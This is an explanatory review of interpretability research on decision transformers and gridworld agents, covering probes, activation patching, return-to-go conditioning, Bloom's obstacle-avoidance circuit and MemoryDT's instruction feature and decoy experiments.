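# Interpretability of decision transformers and other non-language sequence models: what has been found so far

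## What are these models, and how does one look inside them?

A transformer is a neural network that takes in an ordered list of items and, in most uses, predicts what comes next. The best-known transformers are language models, where the items are words or pieces of words. Researchers have also trained transformers on the move records of board games, on runs through mazes and gridworlds (simulated worlds made of squares), on video games and on robot control. All of these networks are sequence models. A network that outputs actions is also a policy, which is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in a situation.

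Interpretability is the effort to find out how a trained network turns its input into output. Its mechanistic branch studies the network's weights, which stay fixed after training, and its activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes for each input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this branch, names the transformers behind AI assistants as the branch's main subject. Most of the tools come from work on these transformers, but they operate on vectors of numbers, so a researcher can apply them to a chess network or a robot policy with little change.

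### From tokens to logits

The items in the list are tokens. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and adds information about the token's position in the list. From then on it keeps one running vector per position, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. A layer has two parts, an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). In the notation of Barez and colleagues, and leaving out a normalisation step, layer $\ell$ computes

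$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Each layer only adds to the vector it receives, so the final vector is the embedding plus the outputs of all the attention modules and MLPs. Researchers can therefore isolate one component and examine how much it contributed to the answer.

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention module contains several heads that work in parallel. A head computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position. For a given position, it compares the query with the keys, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and writes a weighted mixture of the values into the residual stream. In GPT-style models, a mask limits each position to itself and earlier ones, so the network cannot copy the answer from later in the list. The MLP processes each position separately.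 It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix.

An output head converts the final vector into a raw score, or logit, for each possible answer, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The possible answers are vocabulary entries in a language model and moves in a game model.

A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out an identifiable computation. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a toy language model that continues repeated phrases. The input contains the name "Dursley", split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and later a second "D". One attention head marks "urs" as the token that followed the first "D". At the second "D", a head in a later layer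 uses this mark to raise the logit of "urs".

### What a token stands for

The models in this field differ most visibly in what their tokens represent. OthelloGPT, a GPT-style transformer for the board game Othello, learns to predict the next move from the moves so far. Each token is a move, named by the square where a player places a disc, and the input never includes the board. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, has transformer networks in which each token represents one of the 64 squares and whatever stands on it. These networks receive the current position and must output a good move. Researchers have therefore tended to ask whether OthelloGPT reconstructs the current state of the game and whether Leela represents future moves.

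A decision transformer mixes tokens for returns (amounts of reward), observations and actions. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are robot policies, usually built on a pretrained vision-language model. They take patches of a camera image and words of a written instruction as tokens, and output a movement.

The choice of token also determines which experiments are easy to run. Researchers can swap a move in an Othello record, empty a square on a chessboard or reword a robot's instruction, and then compare the activations before and after. In a decision transformer, they can change the requested return without changing anything the agent observes.

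### The decision transformer

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and is trained to maximize the total reward it receives. A standard approach, temporal-difference learning, trains a network to estimate future reward, partly from its own estimates for later time steps, and uses those estimates to choose actions. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu et al., 2021) proposed treating the problem as sequence prediction instead. The model is trained offline, which means it learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories and cannot try out actions during training. These trajectories may come from mediocre or even random play.

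A trajectory normally lists states, actions and rewards. Chen and colleagues replaced each reward with the return-to-go (RTG), the sum of the rewards from that timestep to the end of the episode:

$$\hat{R}_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}.$$

The sum includes $r_t$, the reward that the action at time $t$ itself brings, and it gives late rewards the same weight as early ones. The model's input then consists of one triplet per timestep, laid end to end in order of time:

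$$(\hat{R}_t,\ s_t,\ a_t) \quad \text{for } t = 1, \dots, T.$$

The substitution lets a user condition the next action on the future reward they want, which past rewards do not specify.

Each of the three token types has its own learned linear map into the residual stream, except that a convolutional encoder replaces the linear map for states that are images. The three tokens of a timestep share one position code, unlike in a standard transformer, where each token has its own. *Utilizing Evolution Strategies to Train Transformers in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also notes this difference. The model receives the last $K$ timesteps, or $3K$ tokens. Chen and colleagues used $K = 30$ for Atari video games, except Pong, where they used 50.

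The network is trained to predict, at each state token $s_t$, the action $a_t$ that the recorded agent took, given $\hat{R}_t$, $s_t$ and the earlier timesteps. The loss is cross-entropy for discrete actions and squared error for continuous ones. Chen and colleagues also tried training the model to predict states and returns, but this did not improve performance, so they left it out. The standard objective therefore does not directly train the network to model the environment, and if such a model forms, it is because it helps to predict actions.

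Suppose an agent starts in the first square of a corridor. A step to the left ends the episode with no reward. Three steps to the right take the agent to a coin worth 1, then an empty square, then a gem worth 4. A recorded run that goes right all the way has rewards 1, 0 and 4, so its returns-to-go are 5, 4 and 4. A recorded run that steps left has a return-to-go of 0. In the first square, the training data therefore pair a return-to-go of 5 with "right" and a return-to-go of 0 with "left".

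When the model is in use there is no finished episode from which to compute the sum, and the user supplies a target. Suppose that the target is 5. After every action, the program that runs the model subtracts the reward just received and feeds in what remains:

| Step | Target return fed in | State | Action | Reward received | Target left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | first square | right | 1 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
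| 2 | 4 | second square | right | 0 | 4 − 0 = 4 |
| 3 | 4 | third square | right | 4 | 4 − 4 = 0 |

In training, the token thus describes how a recorded episode ended, but in use the same token is a request, which may be impossible to meet. If the coin had vanished before the first step, the target would have stayed at 5 with only 4 left to earn. No recorded trajectory contains that combination, and the training objective does not determine what the model should do with it.

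Chen and colleagues illustrated the method with shortest paths on a graph. The reward was −1 for every step spent away from the goal node, and the training data were random walks with no expert runs. When conditioned on the largest possible return at each node, the model produced optimal paths. On established benchmarks the results were good for 2021 but uneven. Across three simulated locomotion tasks, the decision transformer averaged 74.7, on a scale where 100 is an expert policy, against 63.9 for Conservative Q-Learning, then a leading temporal-difference method. On the Atari game Qbert, it scored 15.4 against Conservative Q-Learning's 104.2. When the model was given only the current timestep ($K=1$), its score fell from 267.5 to 73.9 on Breakout and from 106.1 to 2.5 on Pong. Chen and colleagues hypothesized that earlier actions help the network identify which of the many policies in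 the data it should continue.

*Decision Transformer for Enhancing Neural Local Search on the Job Shop Scheduling* (2024) applies the design to a factory scheduling problem and lists earlier applications in recommender systems, chip placement and object detection by robots.

### Tools that read activations

A feature is a property of the input or situation that the network represents, such as "this square is empty" or "the target return is high". A common working assumption is that many features correspond to directions in activation space, so a feature's strength is roughly the projection of the activation onto its direction. Barez and colleagues call this a useful approximation but cite several counterexamples. Networks may also store more features than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions. This is called superposition, and it is one explanation for why individual neurons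 often respond to several unrelated things.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a chosen property from a model's activations. A linear probe computes only a weighted sum of the activations $h$ plus a bias, $W h + b$, so researchers use it to test whether the property lies along a direction. A non-linear probe has one or more hidden layers and can detect properties encoded in more complicated ways. To probe a board game model for the content of a square, a researcher records the activations at one layer over many games, labels each with the square's true content, trains the probe on some of the games, and measures how well it predicts the content in the rest.

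The logit lens applies the network's own output head to an intermediate layer, which gives the answer the network would produce at that depth. In a chess or maze model, this gives a ranking of moves at each layer. The method needs no training, but it relies on the middle layers using the same format as the last one. Rai and colleagues report that it fails badly on the language model BLOOM, where the top answer in more than half of the earlier layers was often just the input token. The tuned lens corrects for the mismatch in format with a learned linear adjustment at each layer.

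Probes require the researcher to know in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It rewrites an activation $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, $h \approx Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. In its basic form the training loss is

$$\lVert h - Dz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

so the SAE must reproduce the activation while it pays a price for every direction in play. An activation of 512 numbers might, for instance, become a weighted sum of 30 directions out of 4,096. The researcher then inspects the inputs on which a direction is active and tries to name it. The dictionary is not unique. According to Barez and colleagues, two SAEs that differ only in their random starting point often share fewer than half of their features.

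A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it takes the input of an MLP layer and reproduces the layer's output, rather than describing the activation at a single point. This gives researchers the sparse substitute for the layer's computation that they need to trace a circuit through it.

### Tools that change activations

Ablation removes a component's output to see what changes. The simplest version sets the output to zero. But the rest of the network may never receive a zero there in normal operation, and then the damage is weak evidence of what the component does. Replacing the output with its average over many inputs is milder, but Rai and colleagues repeat a warning that the average may also be abnormal. For example, if the normal values lie on a circle, their average lies at the centre. Resampling avoids this problem by inserting the value from another real input.

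Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. In the corridor example, the clean run could have a target return of 5 and the corrupt run a target of 0, with the agent in the first square both times. A third run repeats the corrupt one, but with the activation of a single component, such as one attention head, copied from the clean run. If the action shifts back towards "right", that head carries enough information about the target to change the choice.

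To measure the swing, researchers usually take the logit difference, here the logit for "right" minus the logit for "left". A component that raises both logits equally has no effect on the choice between them, and the subtraction cancels it out. Probabilities are less suitable because, as Rai and colleagues note, they can miss components that push against the correct answer. The patching score puts the result on a common scale:

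$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupt}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupt}}.$$

Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 in the clean run, −1.0 in the corrupt run and 2.0 after patching. The score is (2.0 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 0.75, so patching this one head restores three quarters of the gap. A score of 0 means no effect and a score of 1 means full restoration. Scores outside that range also occur. For example, a patched difference of 4.0 would give 1.25. The score becomes unreliable when the clean and corrupt runs hardly differ. If their logit differences were 3.0 and 2.9, an increase of 0.2 from patching would give a score of 2.

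One can also copy from the corrupt run into the clean one. This tests whether the behaviour depends on the component, while copying from clean to corrupt tests whether the component can restore the behaviour. The results can differ because another head may do the same job. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the behaviour under study.

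Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction to its activations or scaling that direction within them. When adding, $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The direction $v$ may come from a probe, an SAE, or the difference between average activations in two kinds of situation. Successful steering shows that the direction can influence the output, but not that the network represents the property only in this form.

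### Decodable information and used information

A probe that predicts the content of a square with 99 per cent accuracy shows that the activations contain information about that square, but not that the network uses it. The information may be left over from earlier processing and have no effect on later layers. The probe may also have learned to detect something that merely correlates with the square's content.

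The moves of an Othello game completely determine the board, so any activation that preserves the list of moves also contains the board in principle. A sufficiently powerful probe could learn the rules of Othello and work out the position itself, and its success would then be better evidence of what the probe can compute than of what the network has computed. Success with a linear probe is therefore stronger evidence, and careful studies also run the same probe on an untrained network or on randomly assigned labels. If a probe reaches 95 per cent accuracy on the real labels and 60 per cent on random ones, the 35-point gap, called its selectivity, is more informative than the 95 per cent.

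Establishing use takes an intervention. One option is to delete what the probe found. If $w$ is the direction of a linear probe, the researcher replaces $h$ with

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

which leaves nothing along $w$, and checks whether the network's predictions get worse. A drop suggests that the network relied on the information, provided that the deletion did not damage anything else. The absence of a drop is ambiguous, because the network may hold a second copy elsewhere. A more demanding test rewrites the represented property instead of erasing it, for example by changing a square from black to white in the activations alone, and asks whether the predicted moves become those that fit the altered board. General damage to the network is unlikely to produce so specific a change.

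### Why games and control tasks

Such tests require knowing the truth about the situation, which is a large part of why games appeal to researchers. A few lines of code give the exact Othello board after every move, and a search algorithm gives the shortest route through a maze, whereas nobody can write down the complete state of affairs behind a newspaper article. With games, researchers can label millions of activations without human annotators and generate pairs of situations that differ in a single square.

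Many of the models are small enough that researchers can ablate every attention head in turn, or retrain the whole network from several random starting points to see whether a finding recurs. Robot policies are the exception, because developers build them on large vision-language models.

These models are also attractive to study because the behaviour of interest in a game or control task nearly always unfolds over many tokens. Barez and colleagues observe that most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token, and that the computations behind longer behaviour remain hard to identify and summarise. The agent in the corridor, for example, reaches the gem through three separate predictions, each a step to the right. The network might represent the gem throughout and choose each step to reach it, or it might have learned to go right in any corridor when the target return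 is high. Both would produce the same moves, so a researcher has to look at the activations or move the gem to tell them apart.

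## How does a decision transformer turn a target return into an action?

*Decision Transformer Interpretability* (Joseph Bloom, 2023) gives the most detailed answer so far, but for a very small network. It traces part of the route from target return to action through the weights of a decision transformer with one layer and two attention heads. Studies of larger decision transformers have mostly measured whether the return an agent achieves matches the return requested, and explain much less about how the model uses the requested return to choose an action.

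### A gridworld with moving obstacles

Bloom used Dynamic Obstacles, a task from the MiniGrid library of small gridworlds. The agent can turn left, turn right or step forward, and must reach a green goal square that is always in the same corner. Balls move at random on every timestep. Walking into a ball or a wall ends the episode with a reward of −1. Reaching the goal gives a reward of up to 1, which shrinks with the time taken, and running out of time gives 0. The agent sees only a 7 × 7 patch of squares.

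To get training data, Bloom trained a separate agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and stored the trajectories it produced during training. Their rewards varied, which a decision transformer needs to associate different target returns with different behaviour. Bloom would have preferred to sample agents of varying quality deliberately, but storing the PPO trajectories was much quicker.

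He then trained decision transformers with up to two layers, several widths and contexts of one, three or nine timesteps. The one that most reliably performed well had one layer, a residual stream of 128 numbers, two attention heads and a context of one timestep. It chooses each action from only the current return-to-go (RTG) and observation.

Bloom also removed the layer norms. A layer norm rescales the residual stream by an amount that depends on the whole vector, so one component's effect on the logits depends on the outputs of all the others. Without layer norms, each logit is a sum of contributions from the embeddings, the two heads and the MLP. Bloom mostly measured how much each component added to the forward logit minus the right logit. This leaves out the left logit, but the left and right logits were highly correlated.

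### Three behaviours instead of a dial

To check whether the model responded to its target, Bloom ran 500 simulated episodes at each of several target returns and plotted the average return against the target. A perfectly calibrated model would give a straight diagonal line. This model gave an S-shaped curve that was accurate for targets near −1, 0 and 1 and inaccurate in between.

Bloom did not consider this a serious defect. No training trajectory had a return between −1 and 0, so the data does not determine what the model should do with such a target. To get a particular return between 0 and 1, the agent must reach the goal after a particular number of steps, which is hard when balls keep getting in its way. The data also contained few low positive returns. A commenter on the post objected that randomness alone should not spoil calibration, because early and late arrivals could average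 out to the requested return. If so, the shortage of low positive returns in the data is the more likely cause.

The model behaves differently at each of the three accurate points. Bloom used 0.90 as the high target because the time discount makes a return of 1 impossible.

| Target return | Walks into walls | Walks into obstacles | Enters the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | no | yes | no |
| 0 | no | no | no |
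| 0.90 | no | no | yes |

With a target of −1, the agent could also earn the requested return by walking into a wall, but it does not appear to do so.

### What the ablations showed

The model predicts its action from the state token, and only the attention heads can move information there from the RTG token. Any difference in behaviour between targets must therefore start in head 0 or head 1, though the MLP can process it further. Bloom replaced each component's output with its average, one component at a time, and found similar results when he set the output to zero instead.

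Head 0 matters for avoiding the goal when the agent approaches it from above. With a target return of −1 and the goal directly ahead, the intact model gave "forward" a probability of about 0, and removing head 0 raised it to 0.48. Head 1 matters for avoiding obstacles. With a target of 0.90 and a ball ahead, removing head 1 raised the probability of "forward" from about 0 to 0.9. When the agent approached the goal from the left with a target of −1, removing the MLP raised that probability from about 0 to 0.88. The MLP also amplifies the two heads' outputs.

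Both heads suppress the "forward" action. Head 0 does not promote moving into the goal when the target is positive, and head 1 does not promote moving into obstacles when the target is −1. The preference for "forward" comes largely from the observation embedding, which favours that action when no wall is in the way.

Different components handle the same goal square depending on the direction of approach. The task doesn't force the network to form one general goal detector, because the goal never changes its position or colour and the walls around it never move. Bloom suggests that such regularities give a network many ways to recognise a feature, which makes its computation harder to interpret.

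### How the input code shaped the algorithm

MiniGrid describes each visible square with three numbers, for the object's type, colour and state (whether a door is open, for example). The numbers are arbitrary labels. The type code is 2 for a wall, 6 for an obstacle and 8 for the goal. The usual precaution is one-hot encoding, which gives each label its own input of 0 or 1. Bloom left this out, at first to keep the analysis simple, and fed the raw codes into a linear map. An obstacle's type code therefore contributed three quarters as much to the map's output as the goal's would in the same square.

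For the square directly ahead of the agent, the learned map adds 0.27 times the object code to forward-minus-right and subtracts 0.742 times the colour code:

| Square ahead | Object code | Colour code | Contribution to forward-minus-right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 0 | 0.27 × 1 − 0.742 × 0 = 0.27 |
| Wall | 2 | 5 | 0.27 × 2 − 0.742 × 5 = −3.17 |
| Obstacle | 6 | 2 | 0.27 × 6 − 0.742 × 2 = 0.136 |
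| Goal | 8 | 1 | 0.27 × 8 − 0.742 × 1 = 1.42 |

Together, the two weights strongly detect walls and weakly attract the agent to the goal. Walls stand out mainly because grey happens to have the highest colour code. This direct path from observation to action bypasses the RTG token, so it discourages walking into walls whatever the target return. That would explain why the agent avoids walls even when hitting one would earn the requested return.

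Obstacles hardly differ from empty squares on this path (0.136 against 0.27), so another component has to stop the agent. The code also seems to explain why early versions of the model avoided the goal as well as obstacles. Bloom fixed this by showing the network the final steps of trajectories more often during training.

The table covers only one of the 49 squares in the view, and Bloom found sizeable weights on others. In the comments on the post, someone who appears to be Bloom reports that a better encoding gave mostly similar results that were a little easier to interpret. The raw codes may therefore have affected the particular weights more than how the work is divided between components.

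### The obstacle-avoidance circuit

At the state token, head 1 can attend only to the RTG token and the state token itself, so any decrease in attention to one is matched by an equal increase in attention to the other.

The query and key weights determine how the attention splits. Bloom found that the attention score for the RTG token has a weight of −0.244 on the object code of the square ahead and −0.217 on its colour code. An empty square lowers the score by 0.24. An obstacle, with object code 6 and colour code 2, lowers it by 0.244 × 6 + 0.217 × 2 = 1.90. An obstacle ahead therefore moves attention away from the RTG token and towards the observation.

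The head's value and output weights multiply the object code of the square ahead by −0.864 and its colour code by 0.168. The head scales the sum of these by its attention weight and adds the result to the forward logit. Before scaling, the sum is −0.86 for an empty square and −4.85 for an obstacle, so the more the head attends to the observation, the more an obstacle lowers that logit.

Moving attention away from the RTG token also weakens the push towards "forward". The token's embedding is one learned vector multiplied by the target return, and this vector has a projection of about 1.13 on forward-minus-right. With a target of 0.90, the RTG token therefore carries about 0.90 × 1.13 = 1.02 in favour of "forward", and less of this reaches the state token when head 1 attends to the RTG token less. This loss adds to the new push against "forward", and the MLP amplifies the combined effect enough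 to overcome the forward push from the observation.

This account is incomplete. The figure of 1.13 describes the embedding before head 1 transforms it, so it only approximates what the head passes on. With a target of 0, the product is 0 and there is no push for an obstacle to reduce, yet the agent still avoids obstacles. It is harder to explain why the agent enters the goal square with a target of 0.90. The square's codes give −0.864 × 8 + 0.168 × 1 = −6.74, which should reduce the push more than an obstacle does. The direct path favours the goal by only 1.42, so other squares or other components must make up the difference.

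Bloom presents the analysis as a proof of concept, not as rigorous evidence. He tuned the training to make the model as interpretable as possible. He continued it long after the loss had stopped falling so that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, would favour general solutions over memorised ones. He saw signs that the model performed well long before it became interpretable, which suggests that networks trained in the ordinary way could be harder to interpret. His attributions are linear and his ablation figures come from selected situations, so he could have missed exceptions. The project's code page lists causal scrubbing as future work. In this stricter check, a researcher replaces every activation that should not matter if the proposed circuit is correct, and tests whether the behaviour persists.

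### Does the history of targets matter?

Bloom's network receives one RTG token, while a standard decision transformer receives one for every timestep in its context. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, argue that all but the latest are redundant. Consecutive values differ by exactly the reward received between them:

$$\hat{R}_t - \hat{R}_{t+1} = r_t.$$

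A list of RTGs therefore contains the same information as the latest RTG and the past rewards. In the corridor example, the values 5, 4 and 4 are equivalent to a latest RTG of 4 and past rewards of 1 and 0. Under the standard assumptions for partially observable environments, the observations and actions already contain everything about the past that matters for the next decision, so the policy needs only those in its context and the latest RTG to choose an action.

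The argument fails if rewards contain information that the observations do not. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that redundant rewards can help a network learn, for example when two situations look almost identical but bring very different rewards.

To test the idea, they built a model whose transformer receives only observations and actions. A small linear layer then uses the latest RTG to rescale and shift the vector from which the model predicts the action. On nine datasets from D4RL, a standard collection of recorded trajectories, this model scored about 10 per cent higher on average than an ordinary decision transformer. Nearly half of the total gain came from one dataset for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, where the score rose from 68.3 to 99.4. On the corresponding dataset for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the score rose from 42.5 to 43.0.

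In a second variant that tests redundancy more directly, Wang and colleagues kept the ordinary design but masked every RTG token except the latest. Scores changed by between −0.7 and +1.5 points across the nine datasets. The older tokens seem unnecessary for these tasks, as the theory predicts. But removing them alone brought almost no improvement, which gives little support to the further claim that they harm performance. The large gains appeared only when the researchers also changed how the latest RTG enters the network. On the sliding-tile game 2048, all three designs scored 0.93.

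Wang and colleagues mapped average attention in Hopper and HalfCheetah. The ordinary model spreads its attention widely over the context, while the redesigned model concentrates on recent timesteps, which should be enough in these environments. The researchers infer that the redundant tokens interfere with attention, but the maps do not show whether the change in attention caused the higher scores.

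### When the achieved return misses the target

Users generally set the initial target return above the highest return theoretically possible, according to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026). A target that is too low may lead the model to imitate mediocre trajectories, while one that is too high may take it outside its training distribution, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Benchmark scores from a single high target do not show whether the model would behave differently with another target.

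In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) tested this with a simulated four-legged robot called Ant. They ran 100 episodes for each of several targets and tracked the RTG as the program subtracted rewards from it. The RTG would end at zero if the agent earned exactly what was requested, but for every target it fell in a nearly straight line to far below zero. The agent kept collecting reward at about the same rate after it had met its target.

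Tanaka and colleagues based their explanation on attention in the model's first layer, where the state token that predicts the action attended mostly to other state tokens and very little to RTG tokens. They concluded that information about the target is nearly lost on its way through the network. An attention map is weak evidence for this, because a small weight can still have a large effect if the vector it multiplies is large, and later layers may use information that the first layer doesn't. Bloom's head 1 also complicates the interpretation, because a reduction in its attention to the RTG token is part of how the network avoids an obstacle.

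Tanaka and colleagues then redesigned the architecture so that the model could not bypass the target. One added module attends only to RTG tokens, and another rescales each state and action token according to the RTG at the same timestep. They requested seven evenly spaced returns within the range of the training data and measured the average error on a scale where the lowest target is 0 and the highest is 100. The error fell from 23.2 to 3.5 on an Ant dataset with varied returns, and from 184.1 to 40.7 on the Atari game Qbert. On the HalfCheetah "medium" dataset it barely changed, from 36.9 to 36.3.

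The exception suggests that attention is not the only cause. A single, moderately skilled policy generated all the "medium" data, so the return may depend more on luck than on a choice of behaviour. In that case, the RTG would be of little help in predicting the next action, and training would do little to make the network use it, even if the architecture makes it prominent.

*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) compared several decision transformer variants over a wider range of targets. In HalfCheetah, changing the requested return had almost no effect. Across nine datasets, the ordinary decision transformer had a root mean squared error of 21.39 points on the D4RL scale, where 100 is an expert policy. The design by Tanaka and colleagues did only slightly better, averaging 18.58, and did worse than the ordinary model on one HalfCheetah dataset (50.15 against 30.93).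 Tanaka and colleagues had reported an improvement on the same kind of data. The choice of targets may explain the disagreement, because Yang and Zhang tested targets across the benchmark's whole range of returns and probably requested many that the recorded trajectories never reached.

Two variants that train the model to prefer high-value actions had larger errors than the ordinary model (34.22 and 32.81), although their best scores were considerably higher. A model can therefore perform well at a high target even if it responds weakly to the target.

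Yang and Zhang's own method uses a Q-function, a second network that estimates the future reward an action will bring. During training, they shift all the RTGs in a sequence up or down and penalize the model if the estimated value of its predicted action moves in the opposite direction. This reduced the average error to 9.01. On HalfCheetah "medium", the error fell from 29.22 to 12.36, which fits the idea that imitation alone did not give the model the information it needed about the quality of actions. The simulated runner also moved faster as the target increased.

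In one ablation, Yang and Zhang added a small convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens before attention. This reduced the error on the "medium" datasets from 14.22 to 9.19 and left the best scores almost unchanged. They suggest that the convolution helps attention extract information from the RTG token, but they infer this from performance, and the experiment does not show where that information is inside the network.

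### Circuit-level work since 2023

Activation patching between a high-target and a low-target run of a larger model could test these explanations more directly. If the information about the target disappears after the first layer, patching the later layers should not change the action.

Published work of this kind on decision transformers still seems scarce. Bloom's 2023 follow-up on a model called MemoryDT, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent*, did not yet claim a well-understood circuit. *DT-Circuits* (2026), a software package by Sadhumitha S., offers activation patching, sparse autoencoders, steering and automated circuit search, plus a pipeline that collects PPO trajectories and trains a decision transformer on them. Its project page reports no findings about how any model uses its target return.

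## What features does a decision transformer form, and can they be edited?

The one-layer obstacle model chose each action from a single observation, so it did not need memory. Joseph Bloom's next gridworld model, MemoryDT, has to choose actions based on an object it saw several steps earlier. In *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, Bloom and Bailey (2023) looked for a direction that represents this object and tested whether changing that direction would change the agent's choice.

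### A choice that depends on two facts

In MiniGrid's Memory task, the agent starts at one end of a corridor next to a key or a ball, which Bloom and Bailey call the instruction. Another key and ball are at the far end, one on each side. The agent earns a reward for reaching the object that matches the instruction and nothing for reaching the other. The best route is four steps forward, a turn and another step forward. By the time the agent has to turn, it can no longer see the instruction.

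| Instruction | Key on the left, ball on the right | Ball on the left, key on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Key | turn left | turn right |
| Ball | turn right | turn left |

The correct turn is an exclusive-or (XOR) of two facts. The agent should turn left if exactly one of "the instruction is a key" and "the key is on the right" is true. Changing either fact always changes the correct turn, so a false belief about either one should show in the agent's behaviour. No weighted sum of the two facts gives the correct turn in all four cases, so the network needs non-linear processing.

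Bloom describes the model and its training in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)* (2023). He first trained a separate agent with PPO until it solved the task reliably, then recorded 24,000 of its episodes. He sampled actions at temperature 1 for a third of the episodes and at temperature 5 for the rest. Temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so a higher value makes actions more random. The more random episodes include many failures, and some where the agent wanders off its route and recovers.

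MemoryDT has three layers with eight attention heads each, a residual stream of 256 numbers and a context of 26 tokens, which covers nine timesteps. It walked to the matching object when Bloom set the target return to about 0.9, and to the other object when he set the target to 0. It did not learn the finer relation between the return and the time taken.

The one exception to this routine came when the target was high, the instruction was a key and the key was on the left. At the end of the corridor, the model did not clearly favour one action. If it took its most probable action each time, it turned right twice, which brought the instruction back into view, then turned right again to face the key and collected the reward. With a target of 0 in the same situation, it turned right towards the ball 88 per cent of the time, so it did have information about which turn would lose.

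### Observations as sums of vectors

For each of the 7 × 7 squares in the agent's view, 20 yes-or-no inputs describe the object, its colour and its state. This replaces the arbitrary number codes that complicated the obstacle model. Each input has its own learned vector $f_{i,j,c}$, where $i$ is the column, $j$ the row and $c$ the property. The observation token is the sum of the vectors for everything present:

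$$O_t = \sum_{i,j,c} I_t(i,j,c)\, f_{i,j,c},$$

where $I_t(i,j,c)$ is 1 if the property is present at that square and 0 otherwise. Columns and rows count from 0 at the top left, and the agent always sits at (3,6), in the middle of the bottom row. At the start the instruction is at (2,6), directly to its left.

This design does not encode the fact that a key at (2,6) and a key at (0,5) are the same kind of object, and it has no separate input for "instruction". The instruction appears at (2,6) from the starting position, at (4,2) or (4,3) when the agent looks back, and at (0,5) or (1,5) when the agent turns early. If the vectors for keys at these squares have something in common, the network must have learned it.

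### How the vectors line up

Bloom and Bailey compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite vectors. The vectors for a key and a ball at the same square often pointed in nearly opposite directions. A square cannot hold both objects, and in this task they usually require opposite turns. Objects that appear together tended to have similar vectors, such as a key at (1,2) and a ball at (5,2), which form one of the two arrangements visible from the start.

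Co-occurrence does not explain every cluster. The vectors for keys at (0,5), (2,6) and (4,2) pointed in similar directions, although the instruction can occupy only one of these squares at a time. Bloom and Bailey suggested that the network groups these inputs because they mean the same thing for the agent's next decision.

To extract the shared meaning, Bloom and Bailey applied principal component analysis (PCA) to the vectors for keys and balls at (4,2), (4,3), (0,5) and (2,6). PCA finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first two components explained 85.12 per cent of the variance. Keys fell on one side of the first component and balls on the other at every square, so they took this component as the instruction direction. They report that it explained 60 per cent of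 the variance on its own, but the passage giving that figure counts six vectors, while two objects at four squares make eight.

These percentages are less striking than they look. Eight vectors in four exactly opposite pairs span at most four dimensions, so the first two components would explain at least half the variance whatever the vectors meant. All four keys would also land on the same side about one time in eight if the pairs had no shared meaning.

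Squares outside the chosen set provide better evidence. Bloom and Bailey took the dot product of the instruction direction with every key and ball vector and plotted the results on the 7 × 7 grid as a feature map. The direction was present, in varying strength, at many squares where the instruction can appear, and the dot products for keys and balls were similar in size but opposite in sign.

The second component was harder to interpret. It seemed to separate the starting position from the look-back position, but that interpretation did not fit the values at (3,4) or (4,3). PCA forces its directions to be perpendicular, even if the network's features are not.

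For the two objects at the end of the corridor, the first two components explained 83.69 per cent of the variance. One component reflected the objects' arrangement as seen from the start, and the other reflected it as seen from the end. The network seems to store the same fact in two nearly separate forms, depending on where the agent stands. Bloom and Bailey saw only a faint sign of a single feature shared by both views and suspected that longer training might produce one. They ran causal tests only on the instruction direction.

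### Fooling the model with decoys

If the network adds up evidence along the instruction direction, extra objects at the right squares should outweigh the real instruction. Bloom and Bailey predicted from the feature map that two balls at (0,5) and (4,2) would make the model treat a key at (2,6) as a ball. This input is adversarial, meaning it was designed to fool the model. The real key stays in view, and the training data contain no such combination.

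Suppose a key at the start contributes +1 along the direction and each decoy ball contributes −0.9. With one decoy, the total is 0.1, roughly halfway between a key and a ball. With two, it is −0.8, close to the −1 of a real ball.

Bloom and Bailey edited only the first observation, then measured the logit difference between left and right at the turn, four steps later. They used the patching score, which is 0 for the original observation and 1 for an observation in which the instruction really was the other object. They tested all eight combinations of instruction, target arrangement and high or low target return. With two decoys, most scores were between 0.80 and 0.90, and the best was 0.92. Their list of edits puts one decoy at (2,4), almost certainly by mistake, since their prediction and results both place it at (4,2), where the instruction appears when the agent looks back.

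Bloom and Bailey measured the edited observations and found that the two decoys had not moved the token as far along the instruction direction as a true change of instruction did, which explains the shortfall from 1.

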